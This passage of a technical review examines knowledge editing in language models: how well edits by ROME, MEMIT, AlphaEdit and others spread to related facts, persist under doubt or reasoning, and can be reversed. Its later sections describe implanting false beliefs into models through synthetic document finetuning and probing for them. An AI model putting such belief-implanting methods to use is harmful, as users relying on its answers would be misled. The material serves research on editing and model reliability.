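| Logical generalisation | Prince is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
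| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is still the same person |

The benchmark contains 4,000 edits. Half are real facts that had recently entered Wikidata, and the rest are false facts, split evenly between randomly chosen subjects and popular ones. Cohen and colleagues wrote templates and logical rules for 54 relations and used them to generate about 19 to 27 questions per edit.

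Before scoring, they discarded every edit that had failed on its own prompt and every question that required facts the unedited model lacked. A low score therefore can't be due to a failed edit or a missing fact, such as Carminowe's profession. The table shows average accuracy in GPT-2 XL, in percent, for ROME, MEMIT and MEND.

| Criterion | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logical generalisation | 26.5 | 29.0 | 39.1 |
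| Compositionality I | 37.9 | 35.3 | 17.0 |
| Compositionality II | 37.7 | 39.1 | 13.6 |
| Relation specificity | 37.6 | 39.1 | 34.4 |

The last row is the most worrying. The unedited model had correctly answered these questions about other facts about the subject, but after the ROME edit it got more than 60% of them wrong. Liu and colleagues got a similar result for GPT-2 XL with a different measure.

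A prompt about the founder of Paisley Park Records doesn't contain Prince's name, so by the argument from keys, the second compositionality score should be lower than it is. Either the model sometimes produces a matching key internally, or the edit affects these prompts without one. Cohen and colleagues leave the mechanism to future work.

Cohen and colleagues tested editing methods on models ranging from GPT-2 XL to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. Average scores were between 38% and 66%, and larger models did better. Methods scored much lower on the logical consequences of an edit when its subject was popular. In GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because more facts depend on the edited one when the subject is popular.

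Alias scores were at least 86.8% in every setting, well above the 61% that Yan and colleagues found for renamed subjects in Llama-2. Differences in scoring probably explain part of the gap. RippleEdits excludes failed edits and accepts any answer that contains the target within 20 tokens, whereas Yan and colleagues required the new object to be the model's top prediction. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of RippleEdits changes to Llama 3 in sequence and included the failures in the score. Their paper, *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, reports an alias score of 58.2% for ROME.

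When an edit failed on a related question, it had usually still changed the model's answer. Cohen and colleagues read 200 failures of ROME in LLaMA 7B. The model gave the original object in 20.5% of them, something like "unknown" in 45%, and a wrong object or unrelated text in 34.5%.

They also tried leaving the weights alone and putting the fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". This beat ROME by more than 10 points on average in GPT-NeoX and by 29 in LLaMA. With GPT-3 it averaged between 77.7% and 90.3% on the three parts of the benchmark, but only 31% to 69% on logical consequences. These models could often use a new fact when it was in the prompt, but were much worse at using one that an editor had written into their weights.

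### Chains without written steps

He and colleagues studied chains of two facts in more detail, using ROME on GPT-J. One of their questions is "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?" The answer depends on two facts, that the tallest building is the Burj Khalifa and that the Burj Khalifa is in the United Arab Emirates. An editor can change the first fact to make the Eiffel Tower the tallest building, so that the answer becomes France, or change the second to put the Burj Khalifa in Spain, so that the answer becomes Spain.

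The prompts included example questions with short answers so that the model would answer directly instead of writing out the intermediate step. He and colleagues tested 240 questions with an edited first fact and 359 with an edited second fact. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Alone" means a reworded question about the edited fact itself.

| Edited layers | First fact, alone | First fact, chain | Second fact, alone | Second fact, chain |
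| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 79.7 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 22.5 | 72.1 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 52.6 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 28.1 | 10.0 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 97.5 | 23.3 | 91.6 | 39.8 |

One of the three identified causes of failure is the order of the layers. The model has to work out which building the question is about before it can look up the building's location in a later layer. If the edit stores the new location in layer 5, the model may already have passed that layer when it identifies the building as the Burj Khalifa. Earlier work called this problem "hopping too late". The results fit this explanation, because editing the second fact in later layers improved performance on chains even though the model became worse at recalling the fact alone. But a 10% success rate is still very low. The name "Burj Khalifa" never appears in the question, so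 a key computed from the name may not match well in any layer.

The second cause is rewording. A subject's keys match less well across wordings in later layers (the cosine similarity is about 0.50 at layer 25, against 0.80 at layer 5), so moving the second fact to a later layer to fix the order makes the edit less likely to apply.

The third is overfitting, in which the model answers "Eiffel Tower" when the question asks for a country. To measure it, He and colleagues removed the first-step answer from the possible outputs and counted how many more questions the model got right. These extra questions made up 3.2% of all correct answers after the removal in the unedited model, 29.8% after an edit to layer 5 and 55.8% after edits to six layers. The counts behind these percentages don't match the accuracies in the table. For six layers, the count is 23 correct answers, but an accuracy of 23.3%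 on 240 questions would give 56. The trend is therefore more reliable than the exact values.

The paper's remedy, redundant editing, writes the same fact into several layers so that a copy is available wherever the model uses it. The method computes each edit separately on the original model, then loads all the changed matrices together. Editing six layers raised average accuracy on chains from 16.1% to 31.6%, the 15.5-point gain that the paper highlights.

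All of this gain came from edits to the second fact. For edits to the first fact, accuracy on chains fell from 28.3% to 23.3%. On 100 CounterFact records, specificity dropped from 76.3% with one layer to 17.0% with six, and the fluency score dropped from 620.9 to 289.8, which indicates very repetitive text.

These side effects cast doubt on the gain. When the editor changes the second fact, the correct answer to the chain is the inserted object, here "Spain". The six-layer edit's specificity of 17% suggests that it makes the model produce "Spain" far too readily, and such a model will get these questions right without connecting any facts. When the editor changes the first fact, the inserted object is the wrong answer, and in that case the extra copies didn't help.

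### Chains with written steps

The newest results, from October 2026, are much better. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) edited one fact at a time and then asked two-step questions in the model's ordinary chat template, with no instructions on how to answer. In a typical example, the edit changes the musician Spike Hughes's origin from London to Philadelphia, and the question is which famous food people associate with the city he comes from. The expected answer is cheesesteaks.

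A second language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, graded each answer from 0 to 5 for whether its reasoning relied on the new fact. The table shows the average grades, rescaled to 0–100.

| Model | Unedited | Finetuning | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 8.4 | 33.0 | 25.2 | 49.6 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 3.4 | 17.8 | 9.6 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.0 | 16.6 | 21.6 | 64.6 | 57.6 |
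| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.4 | 49.6 | 43.0 | 65.8 | 60.8 |

Partly correct answers also earn points, so the grades are not percentages of correct answers. For ROME in Qwen3.5-9B, 56.7% of answers got the top grade and 24.2% got zero. On a sample of 100 answers, human graders agreed closely with the grading model (a correlation of 0.88).

Ye and colleagues explain the result by treating each relation as a function. The edit sets $\varphi_{r_1}(s_1) = o_1^*$, for example by making Philadelphia Hughes's city of origin. The model already has a function $\varphi_{r_2}$ that gives a city's famous food, and it learned during training to combine the two. The editor only has to change the first function and leave the rest working.

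In 81.3% of its correct answers after a ROME edit, Qwen3.5 wrote out the first step and then the second. Once the model has written that Hughes comes from Philadelphia, the second step is an ordinary question about Philadelphia, and the layer of the edit no longer matters. This is similar to the "Imagine that" prompt of Cohen and colleagues, except that the model supplies the fact itself.

Ye and colleagues argue that earlier evaluations missed this ability because they tested models on unfinished sentences. Those tests probably do underestimate what an edited chat model can do, but Ye and colleagues scored the two formats differently, so their comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from written steps. They also report that stronger models do better, but the evidence is weak because they tested only four models, which differ in many ways. Even the model with half a billion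 parameters scored within about 16 points of the best.

The model could also get some of the questions right without using the edit. For example, one edit makes German an official language of "English plural", which isn't a country. The question then asks for the language family, which is Germanic for both English and German.

More importantly, these questions name the edited subject, and the edited fact is the first step in answering them, which is the easiest case for ROME and MEMIT. The results don't show that an edit carries over to a reversed statement of the fact, or to a question that describes the subject without naming it.

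Edits also still damage other facts about the subject. On questions such as what Spike Hughes does for a living, Qwen3.5-9B gave the inserted object a higher probability than the right answer in 6.33% of cases before the edit, 67.25% after ROME and 75.33% after MEMIT. Ye and colleagues describe the ambiguity behind this. An edit can teach a model that Spike Hughes comes from Philadelphia, or it can teach the cruder rule that "Philadelphia" follows any mention of Spike Hughes, and both rules fit the edited prompt.

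### Concepts and their instances

*Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024) applied ROME and MEMIT to the definitions of concepts instead of facts about individual things. According to Wang and colleagues' survey, the edits reliably changed the definitions but had limited influence on concrete examples of the concepts.

The argument from keys predicts something like this. If an editor redefines "reptile", the change attaches to that word. The prompt "A crocodile is a kind of" doesn't contain it, so the edit can act only if the model's internal representation of a crocodile produces a similar key. A chat model might first write that a crocodile is a reptile and then apply the new definition, but Ye and colleagues' benchmark has no questions of this type. The same gap would matter to anyone who edits a word for a personality trait hoping to change how a model behaves.

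### Why no finite set of checks is enough

One response to these failures is to write the consequences into the model along with the fact, as Huang and colleagues do. If the president of the United States changes from Biden to Trump, their software uses a logical rule to infer that the First Lady changes too. It also collects facts that should stay the same, such as the capital and the currency. They call the whole group the edit's neighbourhood.

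One experiment used five existing methods to edit only the main fact in GPT-J, then tested related facts. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so, and the edits broke 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit's edits carried over to more of the related facts than ROME's (66.8% against 60.5%), but they also broke more of the facts that should have stayed the same (71.2% against 65.9%).

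The closeness of the keys helps explain why the two tend to go together. More of the preserved facts broke when their keys were closer to the edited key. Facts that should change came out right most often when their keys were moderately close. When the keys were very close but the facts needed different new answers, fewer came out right. Huang and colleagues stress that these are correlations.

Joint Neighborhood Optimization, the method Huang and colleagues propose, searches for the new values of all the related facts together and limits how far each one can disturb the preserved facts. It refuses an edit if the search fails. In Llama 3, it scored 72.1% on logical consequences, 58.2% on two-step questions and 72.4% on other facts about the subject. AlphaEdit, given the same related facts to write, scored 60.5%, 43.2% and 55.7%. Joint Neighborhood Optimization still failed over 40% of the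 two-step questions, even though it writes some of the consequences directly. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that holding back more of the related facts for testing would better measure how far the edits spread.

They also give a formal reason why no such list can guarantee correct spread. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the facts in the neighbourhood and $u$ a fact outside it that should also change. Two edited models can behave identically on everything in $\mathcal{C}$ and differ on $u$:

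$$f_1(k_c) = f_2(k_c)\ \text{ for every } c \in \mathcal{C}, \qquad f_1(k_u) \neq f_2(k_u)$$

No check on $\mathcal{C}$ can tell which of the two models the editor has produced.

With a single edited matrix, such a pair is easy to construct. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys of all the facts checked, and let $\Delta$ be a change to the weights that passes every check. Split the key $k_u$ into a part that is a combination of the columns of $K$ and a remainder $q$ at right angles to all of them. For any vector $w$, define

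$$\Delta' = \Delta + wq^\top$$

Since $q^\top K = 0$, the two changes have exactly the same effect on every checked fact. On the unchecked one, they differ:

$$\Delta' k_u = \Delta k_u + \|q\|^2 w$$

For example, if the only checked key is $(1, 0)$ and the unchecked key is $(1, 1)$, then $q = (0, 1)$, and $w$ can move the unchecked output anywhere without affecting the check. The construction fails only if $q$ is zero, meaning $k_u$ is a linear combination of the checked keys. Keys have thousands of entries, so $k_u$ will almost never be a combination of a few dozen checked keys.

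The argument shows that passing the checks isn't enough to establish that an edit spreads correctly, unless something else connects the unchecked facts to the checked ones. It doesn't show that a given edit will spread wrongly. The same limit applies to learning from examples in general, and an edit is an extreme case because it usually starts from a single example.

Ye and colleagues make the same point about prompts instead of keys. An edit request specifies what should follow certain texts, but two models can both fit those texts perfectly and still respond differently to other questions. Which model the edit produces depends on the criteria built into the method. ROME, for instance, makes the change that least affects how the model handles ordinary text, but that criterion doesn't select for correct answers about the mayor of Rome.

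MEMIT's results can depend on the settings it uses to search for a new value. It normally takes large steps, with a learning rate of 0.5, and then shrinks the result if it has become too big. Ye and colleagues found that this produces vectors whose size is far outside the model's normal range. They changed only the search, reducing the learning rate to 0.01 and allowing 100 steps instead of 25. In Llama-3.1 8B, this version did better on every measure than MEMIT-LTI, which adds three constraints designed to prevent overfitting.

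### When the right answer is undefined

Hase and colleagues object that often nobody can say which other beliefs should change after an edit. This objection applies to the benchmarks too, and to the argument so far, which has assumed that each related question has a correct answer after the edit. Cohen and colleagues concede part of the objection. They don't check distant facts, such as whether changing the capital of France alters the population of Poland, partly because it's unclear how to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect.

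The difficulty also arises close to the edit. In the Prince example, his mother is supposed to stay the same when he gains a sibling. But under one of the logical rules Cohen and colleagues describe, a person's mother is the mother of that person's sibling, so Carminowe's mother would become Prince's mother. It would be just as reasonable to conclude that Prince's mother is also Carminowe's, or that the two are half-brothers with different mothers. The person who writes the rule has to choose, because the edit is consistent with all three.

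Another of their examples replaces Bill Gates's wife with Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina, an Italian noblewoman who lived centuries before him. Applying a rule shows that her husband is now Bill Gates, but not whether he lived in her time or she is alive in his.

The objection is much weaker for real updates. Lionel Messi's move from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami changed which league he plays in, so a model that still gives the French league is wrong. Half the edits in RippleEdits are recent facts of this type. When one of these edits fails to carry over to related questions, the editing method is at fault, whereas a low score on false facts can partly reflect disagreement about what should follow from them.

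A high score has the opposite problem, because the questions can miss details that the edited model adds on its own. Ye and colleagues used MEMIT to change the original language of *Mariana Pineda*, a Spanish play, to Tamil, and asked where that language has official status. Qwen3.5-9B correctly listed places in India and Sri Lanka, but it also called the work a "Tamil epic poem". After another edit, it placed a German railway station in Switzerland, as required, but also put it in the canton of Aargau. Neither the genre nor the canton was specified in the edits or tested by the questions.

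## Whether the edited model holds to the new fact

An edited model may complete "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Rome" without being able to keep to that answer when questioned or use it in reasoning. For example, if a user replies "Isn't the Space Needle in Seattle?", the model might apologise and agree. Asked to plan a visit to the tower, it might suggest a flight to Seattle. It would still get a perfect score for efficacy because it produces the edited answer when prompted.

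Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, used ROME to change the president of the United States from Joe Biden to Donald Trump in Llama-3 8B. The edited model completed "The President of the United States is" with Trump's name. When they put the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before the same prompt, the model completed it with Biden's name instead.

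### Free answering and inflated scores

*The Mirage of Model Editing* found that teacher forcing, which shows the model the correct answer so far as it predicts each token, inflates even the score for producing the new answer. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, measured this effect for three recent methods. They wrote 1,000 zsRE facts into Llama-3 8B and scored the same edits in several ways. RLEdit is the method from *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models*. The table gives the results as percentages.

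| Method | Teacher forcing | Model's own output | Graded by another model | New answer chosen over old |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 45.7 | 18.1 | 34.0 | 33.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 58.9 | 41.9 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 37.3 |

The three methods score nearly the same with teacher forcing but differ by almost 20 points without it. The gap is wider in Qwen2.5-7B, where removing teacher forcing lowers UltraEdit from 74.2% to 23.3% but AlphaEdit only from 90.6% to 64.0%.

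The unedited model's score shows one source of the inflation. One test question asks who discovered the asteroid 14 Irene. The unedited model answers "Aubert", and the edit should change this to John Russell Hind. Under teacher forcing, the tester supplies "John Russell" and the model only has to predict "Hind", which it may well do because it has read the name elsewhere. If it does, it earns credit for part of an answer it would not have given on its own.

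The unedited model already gets 18.1% of the questions right, so not every success after editing is due to the edit. HalluEditBench, a benchmark introduced in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2025), avoids this problem by keeping only questions that the unedited model answers wrongly.

### Doubt in conversation

In an early study of persistence, *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024) made 50 successful MEMIT edits, one at a time, to the chat version of Llama-2 7B. They then had GPT-4 play a user in conversation with the edited model. GPT-4 approached the edited fact through related subjects and never stated the new answer. Human annotators read the dialogues.

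In 38% of the dialogues, the model gave the new answer and later went back to the old one. In another 22%, it retracted the new answer and settled on neither. One edit made Richard Dawkins the author of the novel *Misery*. When the conversation turned to Dawkins's profession, the model correctly recalled that he is a biologist and then contradicted itself about the book. In 16% of the dialogues, the model claimed that something real was fictional, apparently to resolve such conflicts.

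Ma and colleagues also ran larger automatic tests on CounterFact with the 7-billion-parameter Llama. They put the subject's Wikipedia profile, with the old answer removed, in front of the prompt, or had the user doubt the model's answer. The table shows how often the model gave the new answer and how often it reverted to the old one, in percent.

| Prompt | ROME, new | ROME, old | MEMIT, new | MEMIT, old |
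| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As edited | 99.9 | – | 99.9 | – |
| Profile first | 55.7 | 26.3 | 81.2 | 14.5 |
| Profile first, pronoun for the subject | 21.3 | 34.9 | 39.6 | 27.3 |
| User doubts the answer | 16.9 | 40.7 | 24.2 | 33.9 |

The argument from keys predicts the result for pronouns, since "it" doesn't produce the key for "Space Needle". The result for doubt is harder to interpret because one of the two doubting prompts rejects the model's answer and suggests the old one, and chat models also give up correct answers when a user objects. Without the same test on facts the model learned in training, the fall to 16.9% doesn't measure how much weaker edited facts are. A method that keeps the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged did even worse under doubt, dropping from 99.7% to 1.3%.

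These are old and small models. Later tests on newer ones have found the same kind of reversion.

### Prompts that contain the old answer

Xie and colleagues call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to the plain prompt but returns to the old one when certain text is placed before the prompt. They tried three kinds of text: a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question like the one about Biden. For example, after editing a model to say that Tim Cook works for the BBC, they wrote "Apple" ten times before "Tim Cook is employed by". The table shows how often, in percent, the edited model predicted the old answer for edits to CounterFact records.

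| Model and method | Summary | Repetition | Question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3 8B, ROME | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| Llama-3 8B, MEMIT | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| Llama-3 8B, AlphaEdit | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ROME | 59.5 | 48.7 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MEMIT | 74.2 | 79.5 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AlphaEdit | 72.6 | 68.0 | 55.4 |

Xie and colleagues kept a case only if the opening had already made the model revert after an edit by ROME, MEMIT or MEND, so these percentages show how methods do on difficult cases, not how often edits fail in general. They don't show that over 70% of AlphaEdit's edits are superficial. But AlphaEdit was not used to select the cases, and it still failed on most of those with summaries and repetition. The weakness is therefore not limited to the three methods used for selection, and AlphaEdit's protection of other facts does not prevent it.

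To find the cause, Xie and colleagues compared the model's internal states with and without the opening. At the end of the subject's name, the opening slowed the build-up of the new answer in the early layers, but the old answer didn't overtake it there. The old answer came in later, through certain attention heads that write to the last token of the prompt. When they switched off the most prominent of these heads in the ROME-edited Llama-3, the average probability of the old answer fell from 57.2% to 35.6%, and that of the new answer rose from 16.5% to 20.7%.

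They conclude that these heads hold the original knowledge. A simpler explanation is that the heads copy the old answer from the prompt, since all three openings contain it. Switching off a copying head would have the same effect. A second experiment in the paper partly addresses this objection. It used models trained to forget certain facts and an automatic search for strings of text that made them answer anyway. Such strings need not contain the answer. Removing the parts of the later heads most associated with the forgotten answer lowered its probability from 54.0% to 29.0%, but this result comes from only 50 samples and doesn't involve ROME or MEMIT.

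Either explanation is bad news for an editor. A conversation about a corrected mistake will often mention the mistake.

### Choosing between the old answer and the new one

Gu and colleagues tested whether edits persist, using a prompt that didn't lead the model towards either answer. They gave each edited model the question with two options, its answer from before the edit and the inserted one, and asked it to reply with a letter. They call it surface compliance when a model gives the new answer in free text but doesn't choose it in this test.

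The last column of the first table gives the results. After RLEdit, the model wrote the new answer to 72.5% of questions but chose it for only 41.9%, while the unedited model already chose it for 33.7%. After UltraEdit, the model chose it for 37.3%, even closer to that baseline. When Gu and colleagues reworded the test, the unedited model averaged between 38% and 41%, depending on the order of the options, so a change of wording alone could easily produce a difference as large as UltraEdit's.

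AlphaEdit is the exception, because a model edited with it chose the new answer 79.4% of the time, about as often as it wrote that answer. The paper's general claim that editing makes a model imitate the target without changing its memory therefore fits RLEdit and UltraEdit but not AlphaEdit. UltraEdit, for which record numbers of edits have been reported, may leave a model intact after many thousands of edits partly because each one changes so little.

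The edit may have changed the model's memory even if the model picks the wrong letter, because an edit can make the words "John Russell Hind" more probable after a question without making the letter "B" more probable. AlphaEdit's result shows that an edit can carry over to the multiple-choice format, but the test can't distinguish a weak edit from one that only works with particular wording.

Gu and colleagues then added a short passage, written by the unedited model, that supported the old answer. The share of new answers after AlphaEdit dropped from 79.4% to 5.9%, lower than the unedited model's 14.0% with the same passage. With an irrelevant passage, the edited model still gave the new answer 69.4% of the time. The instructions told the model to use the information given as well as its own knowledge, so some deference to the passage was appropriate, but a single invented passage undid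 nearly all the edits.

Gu and colleagues also edited the same 1,000 facts three times, first to the true answer, then to a false one, then back. The model edited with AlphaEdit chose the current target on 79.4% of questions after the first round, 56.6% after the second and 56.8% after the third. They attribute the drop to residues of earlier edits. AlphaEdit's formula may be a more direct cause, because it penalizes changes to the outputs for earlier edits, which the second and third rounds have to change. Anyone who updates a model each time a company changes its chief executive would run into this problem.

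### Reasoning that returns to the old fact

Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, tested whether edits to Qwen3-32B survive such reasoning. They wrote all the facts of a dataset into one model, then asked directly for each fact twice, once with an immediate answer and once with reasoning first.

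MQuAKE-CF contains counterfactual edits. FictBio, which the researchers built, contains realistic changes, such as a new British prime minister with the invented name Eleanor Sterling. The table gives the percentage of edited facts the model recalled.

| Method | FictBio, immediate | FictBio, with reasoning | MQuAKE-CF, immediate | MQuAKE-CF, with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROME | 90.3 | 5.3 | 78.0 | 24.7 |
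| MEMIT | 91.2 | 9.6 | 93.2 | 28.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.5 | 17.5 | 97.6 | 35.5 |
| Finetuning | 100 | 96.5 | 100 | 99.3 |

The drops are very large, even though the model only had to repeat the edited fact after thinking, not answer multi-hop questions, which are known to be hard for edited models. Models finetuned on answers to reworded questions dropped very little, so changing a model's weights does not inevitably cause this loss.

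The implausibility of some edits can't be the main reason for the losses in the table, because the losses were larger for realistic edits than for counterfactual ones. A likelier reason is that the reasoning mentions the subject in many wordings and contexts, some of which don't match the edited key, and once the model has written the old fact, the rest of its reasoning builds on it. Implausibility can still undo an edit, because a model can detect while reasoning that a claim conflicts with the rest of what it has learned. Gao and colleagues found this in a model that they had trained with their own method on final answers only. It recalled the trained claim that Harry Kendall Thaw was married to Vishal Bhardwaj, then labelled it "fictional" in its reasoning and returned to the old fact.

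Ye and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In their tests, Qwen3.5-9B usually wrote out the edited fact and reasoned from it. They made one edit at a time, whereas Gao and colleagues made many, and an edit weakened by other edits may hold when the model answers immediately but fail when it reasons at length first. The models and question formats also differed, so the two studies don't establish how well a single edit holds up during reasoning in a model like Qwen3-32B.

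A different kind of training data did help. Gao and colleagues embed each new fact in an invented news story and generate questions that need the fact as an intermediate step. A copy of the model that can see the story answers the questions, and the edited model learns to give the same answers without seeing the story. On MQuAKE-CF, recall with reasoning was 72.3% after training on answers alone and 97.9% after training on the reasoning as well.

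The stories mattered because when the copy saw only a statement of the fact, it sometimes remarked in its reasoning that the user wanted it to accept something that conflicted with real-world knowledge. A model trained on such remarks learned to treat the fact as a temporary assumption.

### Whether an edit erases the old fact or covers it

Reversion suggests that the old fact is still somewhere in the network. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* tests this on the weights, without leading prompts. The task is to undo a ROME edit using only the edited model, without the original matrix or information about which fact changed.

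The method uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered by size:

$$W' = \sum_{i} \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

ROME adds one rank-one matrix to $W$, usually a strong one. If it is strong enough, it will dominate one or a few of the largest pieces of the edited matrix $W'$, so leaving out the first $k$ pieces should remove the edit and keep most of the rest.

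The paper tested this on 310 edits per model, measuring how often the model's next token was still the edited one and how often it was the one the unedited model would have produced. The table gives these rates, in percent, for each model at one of its best values of $k$.

| Model | Pieces removed | Edited output remains | Original output returns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 1.3 | 94.5 |
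| GPT-J | 14 | 2.3 | 80.0 |
| Llama-3 8B | 15 | 6.5 | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12 | 26.1 | 62.9 |

Removing the largest piece restored 87.1% of the original outputs in GPT-2 XL but only 5.5% in Llama-3, where the edit is spread over several pieces. The method removes edits more reliably than it restores the original outputs, but a quarter of the edits survived in Qwen2.5. One edit made Nissan the maker of the BMW 5 Series, and the model still answered "Nissan" after treatment.

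Most edits in these models, then, overrode the old fact without erasing it. But the result doesn't show that the edited matrix had stored the old fact. ROME leaves all the other layers unchanged, and if several of them can supply "Seattle", removing the override is enough to bring that answer back.

Covering a fact is enough for some purposes. Someone who wants a model to give an up-to-date answer may not mind that the old one is still in the weights. But it is inadequate for removing sensitive information, because anyone who has the weights can try the same procedure. That procedure requires changing the weights, whereas Xie and colleagues recovered the old answer with a sentence.

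### Belief depth

The tests so far each examine one way in which an edit can be shallow. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, combine several into a measure they call belief depth, the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like knowledge from ordinary training. It has three parts:

- generality, meaning that the model uses the fact in related tasks and reasoning
- robustness, meaning that the fact survives the model's own scrutiny and challenges from others
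- internal representation, meaning that the model's internal vectors for the fact resemble those for true statements.

"Belief" here is a name for these measurable properties and doesn't commit anyone to a view about minds.

They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, normally one at a time. The facts fall into four classes of plausibility.

| Class | Example | Conflict with what the model learned |
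| --- | --- | --- |
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None in the training data |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing atmospheric methane | Contradicts technical knowledge on inspection |
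| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science or history |

Slocum and colleagues gave each fact a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it is true, including background, reasons and consequences. They did this partly to settle questions that editing the fact alone leaves open. For example, if gravity follows an inverse cube law, the description can specify whether the year still has the same length. This answers one of Hase and colleagues' objections to editing, but only for the consequences that the description covers.

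The researchers compared three ways of implanting a fact. The first was prompting, for which a language model wrote 20 system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation), each meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the one that worked best. The second was AlphaEdit. The third was synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which trains the model on many generated documents written as if the claim were true.

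In SDF, a language model proposes types of document, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and ideas for each type, then writes and revises the documents. Slocum and colleagues used low-rank adaptation to train a model on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and put a special marker at the start of each synthetic document. Without the marker and the web pages, the trained model brought up the implanted fact in answers to unrelated questions. Finetuning on paraphrases of the description generalized less well than training on varied documents.

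### Prompting, AlphaEdit and synthetic documents compared

One of the implanted facts is that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test generality, Slocum and colleagues asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. The estimate depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. A second language model judged whether each response fit the implanted fact or the true one, leaving out ambiguous responses.

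Prompting and SDF both did well, except on egregious facts. AlphaEdit consistently did poorly, often implanting one aspect or consequence of a fact without producing a coherent whole.

Slocum and colleagues tested whether models would keep to the implanted fact when challenged. In one test, they told the model "You were just finetuned on something false" and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. In another, the model had to find the errors in a text that assumed the fact. In a third, another language model argued against the fact over four turns, pointing out contradictions. Prompted models often gave up the fact, and AlphaEdit also failed these tests. Models trained with SDF mostly kept to the fact and often defended it with details from the synthetic documents.

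Longer reasoning didn't weaken SDF either. The experiment used six facts implanted in Qwen3-32B, the model in which Gao and colleagues saw edits disappear during reasoning, and varied the amount of reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens. The length of the reasoning had almost no relationship to how often the model kept to the implanted fact. In one example, the reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but the model still answered 450°F. Models rarely reversed a position, true or false, once it appeared in their reasoning, so the result may reflect how these models reason as much as how deeply the fact was implanted.

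The internal tests used probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal vectors. The researchers trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements, then applied it to the implanted ones. An implanted fact passed if the probe classified it as true and the real fact as false. Most facts implanted by prompting or SDF passed, apart from egregious ones.

The probe is a weak test of belief because prompted models also passed it, yet they dropped the same facts when challenged. It seems to detect what the model is treating as true at that moment, not what it will keep asserting under challenge.

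In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues looked for any direction in the model's internal space that separates implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They trained a probe on all but one of these 60 topics and tested it on the one left out. Including implanted truths made it harder for the probe to succeed just by recognising synthetic material.

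The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods. It missed only facts implanted with SDF in the two most plausible classes, including all of those after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five before it. The model may still have believed the falsehoods that the probe identified. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe picked up traces of this.

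### Was the comparison fair to AlphaEdit?

AlphaEdit takes a subject and replaces one object with another. The claim about baking temperature fits this form, but a description several paragraphs long does not. Slocum and colleagues therefore turned each clause of the description into a factual sentence and had a language model rewrite each one as a subject with an old and a new object.

Suppose the description says that bakers use 450°F because high heat sets the crumb quickly, and that bakeries therefore replace their ovens more often. This might become three separate edits, about the temperature, the crumb and the ovens. These edits would omit "because" and "therefore", which connect the claims. Some clauses may also lack a natural old object to replace.

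The procedure also produces the kind of batch these methods handle worst, one whose edits share a subject and interfere with one another. Many sentences in a description of cake baking, for example, will be about cakes. Interference between edits would produce the reported pattern, in which one aspect of a fact takes hold and the rest don't, but splitting the text could also produce it. SDF was not limited in this way and trained on tens of thousands of documents.

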